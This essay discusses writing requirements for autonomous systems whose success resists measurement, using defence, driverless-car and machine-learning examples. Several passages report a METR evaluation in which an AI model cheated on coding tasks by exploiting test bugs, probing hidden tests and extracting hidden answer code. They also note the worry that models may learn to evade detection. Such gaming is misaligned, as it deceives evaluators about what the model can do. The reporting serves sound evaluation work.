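# Writing requirements for autonomous systems when success cannot be fully measured

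## What is a requirement for an autonomous system?

A requirement is a written statement of what a system must do, be, or not do, which a buyer can use to accept or reject the system. For example, "the vehicle shall stop within 15 metres from 40 km/h on dry asphalt" is a technical requirement because it includes a measurable threshold and the conditions under which it applies. A requirement that forbids an event, such as "the vehicle shall not enter a marked pedestrian zone", is a negative requirement.

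Requirements engineering is the work of writing and maintaining requirements. Requirements engineers find out what users need, resolve conflicting or impossible requests, write down what remains, check with users that the text matches what they meant, and control later changes. In *Requirements Engineering for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Ahmad, Abdelrazek and colleagues (2022) describe requirements as the channel through which developers and stakeholders (everyone with an interest in the system) communicate.

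Buyers, builders and testers all work from the same written requirements. To refuse a bad product, a buyer needs a requirement that the product fails. The builder uses the requirements to price and design the product, and testers use them to decide what to measure and what counts as a pass. Mistakes in them are expensive. *Requirements*, a Defense Acquisition University guide for US defence programmes, lists growing requirements, rework, unplanned contract changes, higher cost and delay as consequences of too little early discussion with users.

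### From a need to a test

In everyday English, a requirement is anything a person wants or needs, which is too vague to build from. Professional usage is narrower, but it varies. In *Best Practice for Effective Requirements and Measures for Autonomous Defense Systems*, written for an office that helps US defence programmes design their tests (the STAT Center of Excellence), Middleton (2021) found that the US Department of Defense (DoD) has no single definition of the word. Its meaning depends on the document it appears in. The levels the report sets out are easiest to understand by following one need down through them.

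Suppose a land force wants warning of mines, armour and artillery ahead of it. At the highest level, this is a gap in what the force can do, and nobody has yet decided that a machine should fill it. DAU notes that the answer may be "non-materiel", such as a change in training or organisation with no new equipment.

Once the buyer has settled on a system, but before anyone has chosen a design, its users write a capability requirement, which states the outcome they need. Middleton's example is that a system must detect 95% of expected threats for the next ten years. This doesn't name the threats, but Middleton accepts that at the capability level, provided another document defines them, because a capability requirement should leave room for different solutions.

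The next document is the performance specification, which goes into the contract. Under MIL-STD-961, the US military standard for specifications, it gives the required results, the environment in which the item must operate, its interfaces with other equipment and the criteria for verifying compliance, and it leaves the method to the builder. A detail specification, by contrast, prescribes materials and methods of construction, and Middleton considers it of little use for autonomous systems at their present stage. The phrase "expected threats" is no longer specific enough in a performance specification, which must name each threat and its parameters so that the buyer can hold the contractor to account.

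Testers then turn each line into a trial that specifies the type of mine, its depth, the soil, the number of repetitions, and the number of detections needed to pass. Engineers first carry out developmental testing, while the design can still change. DoD's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) treats this stage as preparation for operational testing and for use in the field.

"Requirement" can mean an outcome in the field for the user, a contractual duty for the builder, and a pass mark for the tester. A system can meet one of these without meeting the others. For example, if an enemy fields a new mine in year six, a system that detects every mine listed in the contract may still miss it. The contractor will then have met the specification but not the user's need, because listing specific mines made the specification precise but narrower than the need.

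Engineers guard against some of this drift with traceability, a record that links every requirement upwards to its source and downwards to the parts of the design that satisfy it. In the process that DAU describes, they translate users' needs into functions, set quantified performance for each function, and derive technical design requirements from that performance. The links then expose "orphaned" requirements, which no longer serve any higher need, and "childless parents", which are needs that nothing in the design addresses. Engineers still have to judge whether the lower requirements together meet the need above them, because the record cannot show this.

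### Kinds of requirement, kinds of check

Ahmad and colleagues follow the usual division of requirements into functional ones, which cover a system's features and the rules it follows, and non-functional ones, which cover its qualities and constraints. For example, "the vehicle shall report each mine it finds" is functional, and "the vehicle shall run for eight hours without refuelling" is non-functional. Non-functional requirements are harder to express. Ahmad and colleagues report that for systems built with machine learning, they now include transparency, trust and privacy, which engineers have no instrument to measure.

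Verification checks that a system meets its written requirements, and validation checks that it meets the need behind them. A mine detector can pass verification by finding every listed mine in the trial, yet fail validation because its warnings reach drivers too late for them to brake. NASA's outline for a test plan has a separate matrix for each.

Defence testers sort their measures in a related way, and Middleton defines three kinds. A measure of performance describes the system itself, such as the share of buried mines that the detector finds. A measure of effectiveness describes how far using the system achieves the mission in the expected setting, such as how many vehicles of the column cross the minefield intact. Other equipment, the enemy and the drivers also affect that number, so it reflects the whole arrangement rather than the detector alone. Some writers call requirements at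 this level "holistic", though they use the word in several senses. A measure of suitability describes whether the force can keep the system working where it is deployed, such as the share of days on which the detector is ready for use.

An operational design domain is the set of conditions in which a system's makers intend it to work, such as paved roads in daylight with no snow. A concept of operations describes how people will use the system and divide the work with it. For the mine detector, it might say that the machine searches for mines and marks them, and a sapper decides what to blow up.

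A buyer can usually settle the concept of operations early for conventional equipment. This is harder for autonomous systems, because how much to leave to the machine depends on how well it turns out to perform. DoD's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) therefore calls for test results to inform both the system's developers and the people working out how to use it.

### What makes a requirement good

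Middleton draws on engineering handbooks for eight qualities of an effective requirement:

- Specific: it covers one capability only and gives a definite ground for acceptance or rejection.
- Verifiable: someone can define an objective check of whether the system meets it.
- Clear and concise: every reader takes it the same way, and it has no more detail than its level calls for.
- Accurate: it describes the capability fully, with tolerances in the correct units.
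- Feasible and realistic: builders can achieve it within the limits of cost, schedule, law, ethics, security and safety.
- Necessary: leaving it out would damage some higher-level need.
- Consistent and not redundant: it neither conflicts with another requirement nor repeats one, and its words keep the same meaning throughout.
- Explicit: it includes the conditions under which it applies and those under which it does not.

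Most of the trouble with requirements for autonomous systems comes from making them verifiable. A requirement is verifiable if the parties can describe, before anything is delivered, a check whose result will not depend on who carries it out. Middleton allows four methods: measuring performance under controlled conditions (test), operating the system and watching whether it does what is required (demonstration), inspecting it (examination), and calculating the answer from a model or other data (analysis). Whichever method the parties choose, the acceptance criterion is the evidence or judgement they agree to count as success.

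Middleton gives "adequate" jamming of enemy radar as an example of a bad requirement. Because "adequate" supplies no criterion, two competent testers could watch the same trial and reach opposite verdicts.

A requirement can be verifiable without being numerical, although people often treat the two words as synonyms. An inspector can confirm that a vehicle has an emergency stop button without measuring anything. DAU's list of attributes has separate entries for "measurable/quantifiable" and "verifiable", whereas Middleton's eight qualities include only "verifiable". Middleton also says that each capability requirement should have appropriate quantitative parameters, so the preference for numbers is strong even where the definition does not require them. If a buyer counts only measurable statements as requirements, a need without a number cannot enter the contract. Accepting any agreed and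 objective check lets in more kinds of need, but people must then settle what makes a check objective.

Even a well-written requirement can be too broad to verify. "The vehicle shall avoid obstacles" is easy to check for one obstacle on one road, but nobody can check it for every obstacle on every road, and an autonomous system will meet obstacles that no one thought to test.

### What makes a system autonomous

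Deciding which systems count as autonomous has proved difficult in practice. Porter, McAnally and colleagues (2020), in *Trustworthy Autonomy*, a study for the Institute for Defense Analyses, recount that the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center once asked acquisition programmes that involved AI to identify themselves. None did, although the centre itself had counted several hundred. The lack of an agreed definition contributed to this, though the study acknowledges that budgets and politics may have too.

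Middleton starts with simple machines and moves to more complex ones. A coffee pot on a timer follows a schedule and senses nothing. A thermostat senses the room's temperature and switches the heating accordingly. When snow covers the road, a self-driving car has to judge whether it can keep going, and it must also work out for itself what counts as a valid reason to stop. Middleton defines an autonomous defence system by four properties. It can operate in situations that people did not fully anticipate or test, perhaps with degraded performance; it has some degree of self-direction; its errors carry dangers or costs; and a human may or may not take part while it works.

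Porter and colleagues look instead at which decisions the machine makes, where a "decision" is only a selection among alternatives and implies no awareness. They borrow a theory of problem solving that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon published in 1972. In that theory a task is a set of possible states of the world together with the procedures that lead from one state to another. Whoever performs the task must have a goal, form a picture of the current state, and pick a procedure that leads towards the goal. Each step can belong to a person or to the machine:

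- Executive autonomy is the setting of goals and limits, such as "I should turn left at the next street" or "I should avoid hitting pedestrians".
- Perceptual autonomy is the judgement of what the situation is, such as whether a person is looking at the vehicle.
- Procedural autonomy is the choice of what to do next, as when an autopilot adjusts the controls to hold an altitude.

Porter and colleagues apply these labels to tasks, not whole machines. Clearing a minefield involves picking a path, telling mines from other objects, and disarming the mines. A system might choose the path and identify the mines while a person decides whether to disarm them. A tester learns very little from hearing that such a system is "partially autonomous", so Porter and colleagues recommend naming the decisions instead. This also helps the author of a requirement, who has to know which decisions it must cover.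 Porter and colleagues also warn against ranking the three kinds by danger. A machine that mistakes a friendly vehicle for a target while pursuing a human's goal can do as much harm as one that sets its own goals, although people worry most about the second kind.

Porter and colleagues' definition deliberately departs from DoD's directive on autonomy in weapons, which separates autonomous from semi-autonomous systems by the degree of human supervision. Supervision belongs to the concept of operations. They want a definition based on what a system can do, because testing has yet to establish how far to trust it alone. Trials with a human ready to intervene do not show how the machine performs unattended, and unattended trials do not show whether the human could have stepped in.

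This approach includes very simple devices. Porter and colleagues admit that a landmine qualifies, because it "perceives" a footstep, and by the same logic a thermostat would too. Middleton's phrase about unanticipated situations helps distinguish such devices from more complex systems. An engineer can write down the correct response to every situation a thermostat can meet, because each is a reading on one scale, but no engineer can do that for snow on roads. It also matters how well people understand the device. Testers know exactly what sets off a pressure mine, so they can infer how it will behave in conditions they never tried. A mine that combines several sensors makes the same decision in ways that are much harder to follow.

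Written specifications are less complete for systems that use machine learning because, as Ahmad and colleagues point out, data also shape how these systems behave. Their review of 43 studies found that existing requirements practice did not adapt well to building such systems. The search ended in mid-2021, and 13 of the 43 papers proposed an idea without any empirical investigation, so the review is better evidence that a gap existed then than of how to fill it.

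The central difficulty predates machine learning, and Middleton explains it in terms of the operator. The buyer of a crewed vehicle could specify the engine, armour and sights, and leave the crew to decide whether a shape in the tree line was a tank or a tractor. The army obtained that judgement by selecting and training people, so the contract for the vehicle did not have to specify it. Without a crew, the judgement becomes part of the product. Someone must specify how well the machine has to perceive, which conclusions count as correct and what it should do when its priorities conflict, all against an enemy who will adapt to its behaviour. Testers must then check the result, but Middleton observes that the existing measures of perceiving, reasoning and planning were designed for people.

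## Why can success not always be expressed in numbers?

A buyer who hands a crew's judgement over to a machine needs grounds for accepting or rejecting how the machine judges. People often object that good judgement can't be expressed in numbers, and they may mean any of three things:

- **No agreed quantity.** The parties disagree about what would count as success. Two officers watch an uncrewed ambulance leave one casualty in order to reach three others, and they can't agree whether it did well.
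- **Only a proxy.** The parties agree on the goal, but testers can measure only something that stands in for it. An army wants drivers to trust a mine detector as far as it deserves, and testers can count only how often drivers obey its warnings.
- **Too many trials.** The parties agree on a quantity and testers can measure it directly, but nobody can afford enough trials to show that the system meets the threshold. A limit of one death per hundred million miles is an example.

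More testing would help with the limit on deaths, but the two officers could watch the ambulance a thousand times and still disagree.

### No agreed quantity

People expect a human decision-maker to do something "reasonable". Leahy, Asgari and colleagues (2024) point out in *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* that what is obviously reasonable to a person is very hard to write down as requirements for a machine. One reason is that aims conflict. In an example from their paper, a vehicle's onboard software detects that the brakes are weaker than they should be. The vehicle could start braking earlier, stop altogether, or continue only in less hazardous conditions. Engineers can measure the delay and risk of each option, but somebody still has to decide how much delay a given reduction in risk is worth.

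The same problem affects measures that look purely technical, such as accuracy. Two recognition systems may each label 95% of vehicles correctly, even though one confuses lorries with buses and the other confuses friendly tanks with enemy ones. Porter and colleagues note that some kinds of error matter more than others, and that the right weights may change from one mission to the next. Sometimes people also disagree about the correct answer, such as how much collateral damage is acceptable. A tester who scores a machine's estimate of the acceptable amount is then measuring how closely it matches someone's opinion.

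Testers also have no standard for judging what a vehicle does in a situation nobody foresaw, even if they can record its behavior exactly. Listing more situations reduces the number of such cases but does not eliminate them.

Outcomes can also mislead. Suppose a vehicle must choose between a road with a 2% chance of a mine and one with a 10% chance. It takes the safer road and hits a mine. A tester who scores only the outcome will mark this good decision as a failure, and will pass a vehicle that took the riskier road and got through. Luck would even out over several hundred similar journeys, but few missions repeat that often under similar conditions. Porter and colleagues add that a mission may fail because the machine carried out a sensible goal badly, and that early choices limit later ones, which makes it hard to trace a result back to the decision that caused it. They suggest measuring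 progress along the way, much as American football statisticians record yards gained as well as the final score.

Even when a test produces a number, the result can depend heavily on how success is defined, as a recent evaluation of an AI model shows. In June 2026, METR, a nonprofit research group that measures what AI systems can do, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). METR reports its results as a "50% time horizon", the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The test used more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

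The model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. METR calculated the horizon under three scoring rules:

| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
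| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range where METR trusts its tasks |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, although all three come from the same evaluation. Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several informative long tasks, so it isn't a neutral compromise. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. The intervals are wide, so some of the spread may be due to chance. A larger set of tasks would narrow the intervals, but someone would still have to choose which row to use. A buyer who wants work done within the rules needs the first row, because a program that passes by stealing the answer is no use to them.

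The parties can settle this kind of disagreement before the trial by writing down the scoring rule, the weight of each kind of error, and who will rule on unforeseen cases. They can judge a decision by the information available when the machine made it, which usually means asking experts to review the reasons for it. If two scoring rules are defensible, testers can report results under each, as METR did. These steps make the number usable, but they can't show that the parties agreed on the right thing.

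### Only a proxy

Engineers routinely use proxy measures, often with good reason. Bishop (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, a post to a mailing list on system safety, suggested judging driverless cars by crashes instead of deaths. Crashes are far more common, so he estimated that about a million test miles would be enough to compare a driverless car's crash rate with a human's. He argued that driverless cars will still have seat belts and air bags, which stop many crashes from becoming fatal.

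The crash count is a good proxy for deaths only to the extent that the two rise and fall together, and that link can weaken once a builder starts working to lower the count. The easiest way to halve the count might be to eliminate scrapes in car parks, which would leave the number of people killed at high speed unchanged.

This is an instance of Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who made the observation about monetary policy in the 1970s. In its popular form, the law is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. There are usually two ways to raise a score: do more of what the goal requires, or do something that raises only the score. The second is uncommon when nobody is trying to raise the score, so the score tracks the goal well. Optimisation favours the easiest ways to raise the score, and a more capable optimiser will find more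 of them.

The best score can overstate a design's quality even when nobody exploits the measure. If each score is the design's true quality plus some error, the highest scorer among a thousand designs probably has an unusually favourable error as well as high quality. The buyer should therefore expect it to do worse in use than in the test.

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol also documents attempts to score well on a proxy without meeting the goal it stands for. In some tasks, the goal was a program that did what the task asked, and a hidden set of tests served as the proxy. In one task, the model put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had run on the same software set-up. It cautions that prompts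 and task wording can affect the rate, so the rate doesn't reflect only the model's inclination to cheat. METR's agreement with OpenAI gave the company the right to review and approve the post, though METR says this changed no conclusions.

The rate of detected cheating is itself a proxy for honest behaviour. METR writes that it could become *more* concerned if future models misbehaved much less often in its tests, because they might have learned to avoid detection. It also approves of OpenAI's decision not to train the model against its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, because such training could teach a model to hide its intentions while still misbehaving.

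When a test measures the wrong thing, repeating it only makes that measurement more precise. Testers can instead use several proxies that are unlikely to fail in the same way, keep some of them hidden from the builder, examine how the best-scoring runs earned their scores, and check occasionally whether the proxies still track the goal. Porter and colleagues recommend measuring a system's flexibility alongside its performance, because a builder can improve performance on one task by over-optimising for it, which leaves the system less able to handle later changes and related tasks.

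### Too many trials

Negative requirements, which state what a system must not do, are the clearest case of a quantity that people can define and count but not affordably demonstrate. Tate and Sparrow (2018), in *Acquisition Challenges of Autonomous Systems*, explain why autonomy produces so many of them. A rifle's safety certificate covers hazards such as the rifle exploding in the user's face, but not whether a soldier will fire it at friendly troops. If a machine decides when to fire, its design must also prevent it from firing at friendly troops, and the buyer may want evidence that it does.

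Evidence that a system will never do something is hard to produce. A marksman can show that he can hit a six-inch target at 400 metres by hitting one. He can't show in the same way that he will never shoot a civilian, because a single failure after any number of clean trials would disprove the claim. Tate and Sparrow observe that armies don't try to prove it. In practice, buyers accept reasonable confidence that the event is rare enough.

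The cost of that confidence follows from a short calculation. Suppose that a system fails with probability *p* in each trial, and that the trials are independent. The chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is no higher than *p*, testers need a clean run so long that a system failing at rate *p* would manage it only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3 / *p*

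The 3 appears because ln(0.05) is about −3, and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small. Conversely, *n* trials without a failure give an upper bound on the failure rate of about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* credits it to a 1983 paper by Hanley. A surgeon who has done 30 operations without a death can rule out only a death rate above about 10%. For a bound of one in a million, testers need about three million clean trials. If one trial fails, they need about 4.7 million in total for the same bound.

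Leahy and colleagues give the example of a car that must have fewer than one accident per million hours on major highways in daylight. By the rule of three, a single car would have to drive for three million hours without an accident to show that it meets this requirement, which is about 340 years without a break.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, did this calculation for deaths on American roads. Human drivers were then involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars did no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars running day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to drive that far.

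That is the least demanding test of the death rate, because it assumes the fleet has no fatal crashes. To estimate a death rate of that size to within 20%, the fleet would need to drive 8.8 billion miles. To show that the cars were 20% safer than human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it was real, it would need about 11 billion miles, or roughly 500 years. Tests for more common events require far less driving, with 3.9 million failure-free miles needed for reported injuries and 1.6 million for reported crashes. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers couldn't establish safety by test-driving alone before releasing the cars.

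Driverless cars have since covered distances on that scale. In September 2026 Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reported more than 270 million miles up to the end of June. The total is close to Kalra and Paddock's, but this isn't the test they described. Their figure assumes no deaths, whereas Waymo's announcement gives no count of fatal crashes, and Waymo was already selling rides to the public while its cars built up the miles. Waymo does report 82% fewer crashes with injuries than its benchmark for human drivers, and Kalra and Paddock thought that miles driven could settle questions about such common events. The comparison is the company's own, however, and Quartz (2026) reports analysts' caution that the cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance.

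Adding up miles also assumes that the car stays the same. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, another mailing-list post, Koopman (2025) calls the RAND calculation dated and lists reasons why a simple total may mislead. Every software update or change in the surroundings may invalidate the earlier experience. If the new version differs enough, the count towards 275 million miles restarts.

Another limit of the rule of three is that its bound applies only to the mix of situations from which testers drew their trials. Testers learn almost nothing about a crowded junction from three million runs down the same empty road. Tate and Sparrow call the set of all relevant combinations of conditions the "state space", and it grows very fast as conditions are added. Ten conditions with five possible values each give nearly ten million combinations, and twenty give about 95 trillion.

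Engineers test car tyres successfully even though tyres also have a large state space. They use design of experiments, a branch of statistics, to choose a small number of informative combinations of conditions and infer the results for the rest. According to Tate and Sparrow, this works when engineers know which conditions matter, there aren't too many of them, performance changes smoothly between the tested points, and engineers know in advance where it might change sharply. For tyres, engineers get that knowledge from physics. They have no comparable theory for autonomous systems, so they can't assume that a vehicle that behaved well in separate tests at dusk and in rain will also behave well in rain at dusk.

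Several remedies reduce the number of trials:

- The builder can make the forbidden event physically impossible. If a mechanical stop prevents a robot arm from reaching the operator, an inspector can check the stop.
- The buyer can narrow the operational design domain, so that there are fewer situations to cover.
- Engineers can break a rare event down into more frequent ones. Leahy and colleagues describe how they derive reliability figures for sensors, actuators and control systems that together should meet the safety target, though they add that the method must evolve to deal with machine reasoning.
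- Testers can search deliberately for failures instead of waiting for them, which is Tate and Sparrow's main recommendation.

Prior knowledge can also replace some of the trials. The rule of three uses only the count. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, recommend a Bayesian calculation, which combines the count with what people already have reason to believe. If earlier evidence is worth two million clean trials, for example, one million more will give the bound of one in a million. People may then dispute whether the earlier evidence is worth that much. A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, the discussion in which Koopman also took part, says that confidence in a car after a period of safe driving depends heavily on how much confidence there was before.

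### Does "unquantifiable" only mean "not yet analysed"?

A serious objection to much of this is that anything that matters must make an observable difference. People can count or at least rank whatever they can observe, and even a rough measurement is useful if it reduces their uncertainty. On this view, a person who calls a need unquantifiable has usually not yet worked out what they mean by it. For example, the seemingly subjective requirement "Drivers should trust the mine detector appropriately" becomes measurable once someone specifies what inappropriate trust looks like. Testers can then count how often drivers ignore correct warnings and how often they obey false ones.

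Porter and colleagues sympathize with this view. They reject the claim that nobody knows how to test autonomous systems, and point out that institutions already certify the judgement of doctors and drivers. They also cite AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. Its designers found a way for it to assign a value to mid-game positions, which Porter and colleagues count among the team's great insights. They want similar measures of progress for military missions.

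Much of the objection is right. Anything worth requiring should make some observable difference, and an engineer who says that a need cannot be expressed as a number should be able to explain why. Many vague requirements would become measurable if their writers tried to explain this.

But AlphaGo's designers had an advantage that many buyers lack. Everyone agrees who has won a game of Go, so the designers could value a position by how much it contributed to winning. The two officers watching the ambulance don't agree on what counts as success, and more data about the casualties won't change that. METR had already identified the cheating attempts behind its three estimates, but it still had to decide whether to count them as successes. Road deaths are also easy to count, but a buyer who must accept or reject a car before its release can't wait for hundreds of millions of miles of evidence.

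## How far do technical requirements reach?

Despite these limits, a buyer who gives up on numbers loses a great deal. A threshold gives the builder and the testers the same target, and the builder can demand payment for a vehicle that reaches it. Stating a number also reveals disagreements early. An officer who wants a range of 200 km and one who wants 300 km could both sign a request for "long" range, but they would have to settle their difference before signing a request for a specific distance.

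Numerical limits can settle some conflicts between aims. Middleton's example of a bad requirement called for "adequate" jamming of enemy radar and also told the system to minimise the power it transmits. More jamming takes more power, and the requirement gave no way to balance the two. In his rewritten version, the signal-to-noise ratio against the most important threat must lie between 3 to 1 and 5 to 1. The lower limit ensures enough jamming, and the upper limit restricts the power. If no listed threat is close enough to matter, the system must transmit less than half a watt. Somebody still has to choose these figures, but they do so before the contract is signed instead of leaving the balance to a programmer.

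### A vehicle that keeps formation

Middleton's fullest example is an imaginary uncrewed vehicle that screens a crewed land force by traveling with it, warning it of threats and jamming them. A first draft requires the vehicle to "maintain assigned formation position for 95% of maneuver operations". Middleton would accept this in a document about general needs but not in a contract. The draft doesn't define the position or how precisely the vehicle must hold it. A builder could also take the 95% to mean holding position for 95% of the time in each operation, or holding it throughout 19 operations out of 20.

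His replacement has several clauses:

- **Position:** the vehicle stays 400 to 800 metres to the side of the nearest friendly manoeuvre vehicle, and 600 to 1,200 metres from it lengthwise.
- **Movement:** it starts and stops within 10 seconds of that vehicle, and matches its speed to within 5 metres per second and its direction to within 10 degrees.
- **Jamming:** when it jams a threat, it lines up on the best axis for doing so without leaving the position limits.
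- **Safety:** it obeys separate rules on manoeuvring and obstacles.
- **Recovery:** if it is out of position, it starts to return within 10 seconds, at more than 10 metres per second.
- **Reporting:** if it is out of position, it sends a warning with the reason. If it has no position for the nearest friendly vehicle, it sends a warning of its own position.

The builder can now make design decisions. The permitted band is 400 metres wide, so a navigation error of 10 metres matters little. The ten-second limit rules out software that takes a minute to plan a route. The tester can put a satellite receiver on each vehicle and check most of the clauses with a map and a clock.

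Middleton rejects scoring the vehicle by the percentage of mission time it spends in position. Vehicles that fail in different ways can get the same score. Suppose two vehicles are each out of position for 30 minutes of a ten-hour mission, so both score 95%. One drifts 20 metres too wide on thirty occasions, for a minute each time, while the other loses the column completely for half an hour.

Middleton would instead have testers record three things throughout the mission: the actual spacing, the spacing measured by the vehicle's perception system, and the status of its safety warnings. If the two spacings differ, developers know to work on perception. If they agree and an obstacle warning was active, the tester can check whether there was an obstacle. If there was, the vehicle may have done the right thing. If there wasn't, developers should look at how it decides when a safety rule applies.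 If the vehicle was only slightly out of position, the user may decide to relax the limit. Testers can still calculate the percentage from these traces, which contain information that the percentage leaves out.

A trace doesn't contain a pass mark, however, and Middleton's replacement requirement drops the 95% and gives no other figure. A vehicle that strayed every few minutes, reported why and returned promptly would satisfy the clauses on recovery and reporting, but the parties could still argue about whether it had kept formation.

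### Meeting every clause and missing the purpose

Suppose the vehicle travels 900 metres behind the last vehicle in the column and 600 metres to its right. It starts, stops and turns on time, and meets every clause. The column then drives into a minefield, because the vehicle that should have found the mines was at the back. The distance limits don't specify whether the vehicle should be ahead of the column or behind it. The first draft was better in this respect, since the word "assigned" at least let a commander put the vehicle in front.

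Adding "ahead of" would fix this case but not others. A vehicle 900 metres ahead of the column might drive along a valley floor with a ridge between its sensors and the enemy's tanks. To exclude that, the writer would need a clause about what the vehicle must be able to observe, which depends on the terrain and where the enemy might be.

The clauses can also penalise good judgement. Suppose the column halts with a crest 1,400 metres ahead of the leading vehicle. An experienced crew might drive 200 metres past the limit to look over it. An uncrewed vehicle that did this would break the rule on stopping, the limit on distance and the duty to return within 10 seconds. It could report its reason, but no clause would excuse the breach. Middleton allows that a vehicle may be "working as intended" when it leaves its position to avoid a real obstacle, but the crest isn't an obstacle, and the vehicle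 would be leaving its position for the sake of the mission.

Two of the clauses contradict each other. If the column is moving at 3 metres per second, the speed-matching rule caps the vehicle at 8 metres per second, while the recovery rule requires more than 10. Anyone can find the conflict with simple arithmetic because both rules contain numbers, and one extra phrase would settle which rule takes priority. Middleton recommends writing requirements from standard templates, partly because software can then convert them into logic and check them for consistency and completeness.

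The numerical requirements therefore fixed the distances, reaction times and reports that the builder and tester might otherwise have understood differently. They left out which side of the column to protect, what the vehicle should be able to observe, how long it may be out of position, and which reasons justify leaving. Middleton's measure of effectiveness addresses some of these omissions by comparing the vehicle's position over time with the best position for electronic warfare, given where friendly and enemy forces are. Testers can use the measure only if everyone trusts the calculation of the best position. The measure also covers only jamming, so a vehicle could score well and still miss the mines.

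### What changes when a component learns from data

A programmer can turn "stay between 400 and 800 metres" into code directly, but not "detect pedestrians", so engineers train a component on labelled images to do that. *How Mature is Requirements Engineering for AI-based Systems?* (Umm-e-Habiba, Haug and colleagues, 2024) cites a pedestrian detector as an example of something hard to specify unambiguously.

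Part of the difficulty is that "pedestrian" may or may not include a person in a wheelchair, a cyclist pushing a bicycle, or a driver stepping out of a parked car. "Detect" is just as unclear, so the writer has to specify a distance, how much of the body must be visible, and how quickly the detector must respond. The requirement must also limit false alarms, because otherwise a detector could meet it by reporting pedestrians everywhere.

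If the requirement leaves these questions open, the people who label the training images will answer them. One may label the driver as a pedestrian while another doesn't, and the detector will learn from both labels. Habibullah's doctoral thesis, *Non-Functional Requirements for Machine Learning Systems* (Chalmers University of Technology, 2025), lists inconsistent labels and missing labelling guidelines among the most critical data problems for car perception systems.

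In *Requirement Engineering Challenges for AI-intense Systems Development*, Heyn, Knauss and colleagues (2021) point out that an object detector is considered to meet its requirements as long as it reaches the promised accuracy, even though it will sometimes miss real objects and report ones that aren't there. A single miss therefore doesn't prove a breach of contract, and engineers have to write requirements for such components in terms of data and error rates.

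Technical requirements can cover the data used to train and test a system. *Overview of Initiatives Suitable for Learning Assurance of AI-Based Military Products*, by de Cacqueray, Ribas de Amaral and Capdevila Llompart of Airbus, gives an invented example in which a camera system on a tanker aircraft has to locate F-15s and F-16s as they approach to refuel. The system must work in clear and cloudy skies, which the paper refines into four lighting conditions: sunny mornings, cloudy mornings, sunny afternoons and cloudy afternoons. Each condition must supply 25% of the images used for training and for most of the tests. Other requirements fix the mix of aircraft, with 10% of images containing none, and forbid using the same image in more than one dataset. A reader can see at once that the four conditions leave out night, and can ask the customer whether that is deliberate.

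**Performance floors.** The Airbus example sets one minimum score, averaged over the whole test dataset, so a detector can meet it while performing poorly in some conditions. If four lighting conditions are equally common, a detector that finds 98% of aircraft in three of them and 66% in the fourth finds 90% overall. A buyer who needs 90% in every condition must require it for each one.

Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, considers a driverless train that may miss at most one person in 100 million on the track. If it misses one light-skinned person in 10 billion and one dark-skinned person in 50 million, and the two groups are equally common, the average is almost exactly at the limit, although the train misses dark-skinned people 200 times as often. Wiesbrock concludes that the limit must apply to each group separately. By the rule of three, testers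 would need about 300 million trials per group without a miss to show by counting alone that the train meets the limit.

**Confidence intervals.** A test gives only an estimate of the failure rate, so the requirement should also specify how certain the estimate must be. For small failure rates, Wiesbrock gives the number of randomly chosen test cases as

*n* ≥ (*z* / *d*)² × *p̂*

where *p̂* is the failure rate in the test, *d* is the margin of error, and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Suppose that the contract allows a failure rate of 1%, and a detector fails in 24 cases out of 4,800, or 0.5%. The margin is 0.2 percentage points, so the interval runs from 0.3% to 0.7% and the detector passes. To get the same precision for each of four lighting conditions, the tester needs 19,200 cases.

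A second formula in Wiesbrock's report divides the risk of a wrong verdict between the buyer and the builder. For example, the buyer might want at most a 5% chance of accepting a detector that fails 1% of the time, and the builder might want the same limit on the chance that a detector with a true failure rate of 0.5% is rejected. About 3,130 cases would satisfy both.

Results from inside the operational design domain don't carry over to conditions outside it. Heyn and colleagues describe a sensor that learns to recognise electric arcs in a switchboard so that a circuit breaker can trip in time. If the components age, or someone installs an identical sensor in a switchboard with different loads, the arcs may look different and nobody can guarantee that the sensor will still recognise them.

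The buyer therefore also needs requirements for the domain's boundary, covering how quickly the system must recognise that it has left the domain and what it must do next. If a car's domain ends at "heavy rain", the writer has to define heavy rain, and the car needs a way to measure it. The conditions can also impair the sensor, as when a camera can't reliably measure fog because the fog blinds it. The builder still has duties once the car has left its domain. Heyn and colleagues say that a highly automated car must still be able to stop safely if an accident or malfunction suddenly changes its situation.

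In defence, the customer may not be able to describe the domain fully. De Cacqueray and colleagues warn that the customer may have to keep operational details secret, so the builder trains and tests the system for the wrong conditions. They suggest involving the customer in the training and filling gaps with synthetic images.

### Describing the operating domain with probabilities

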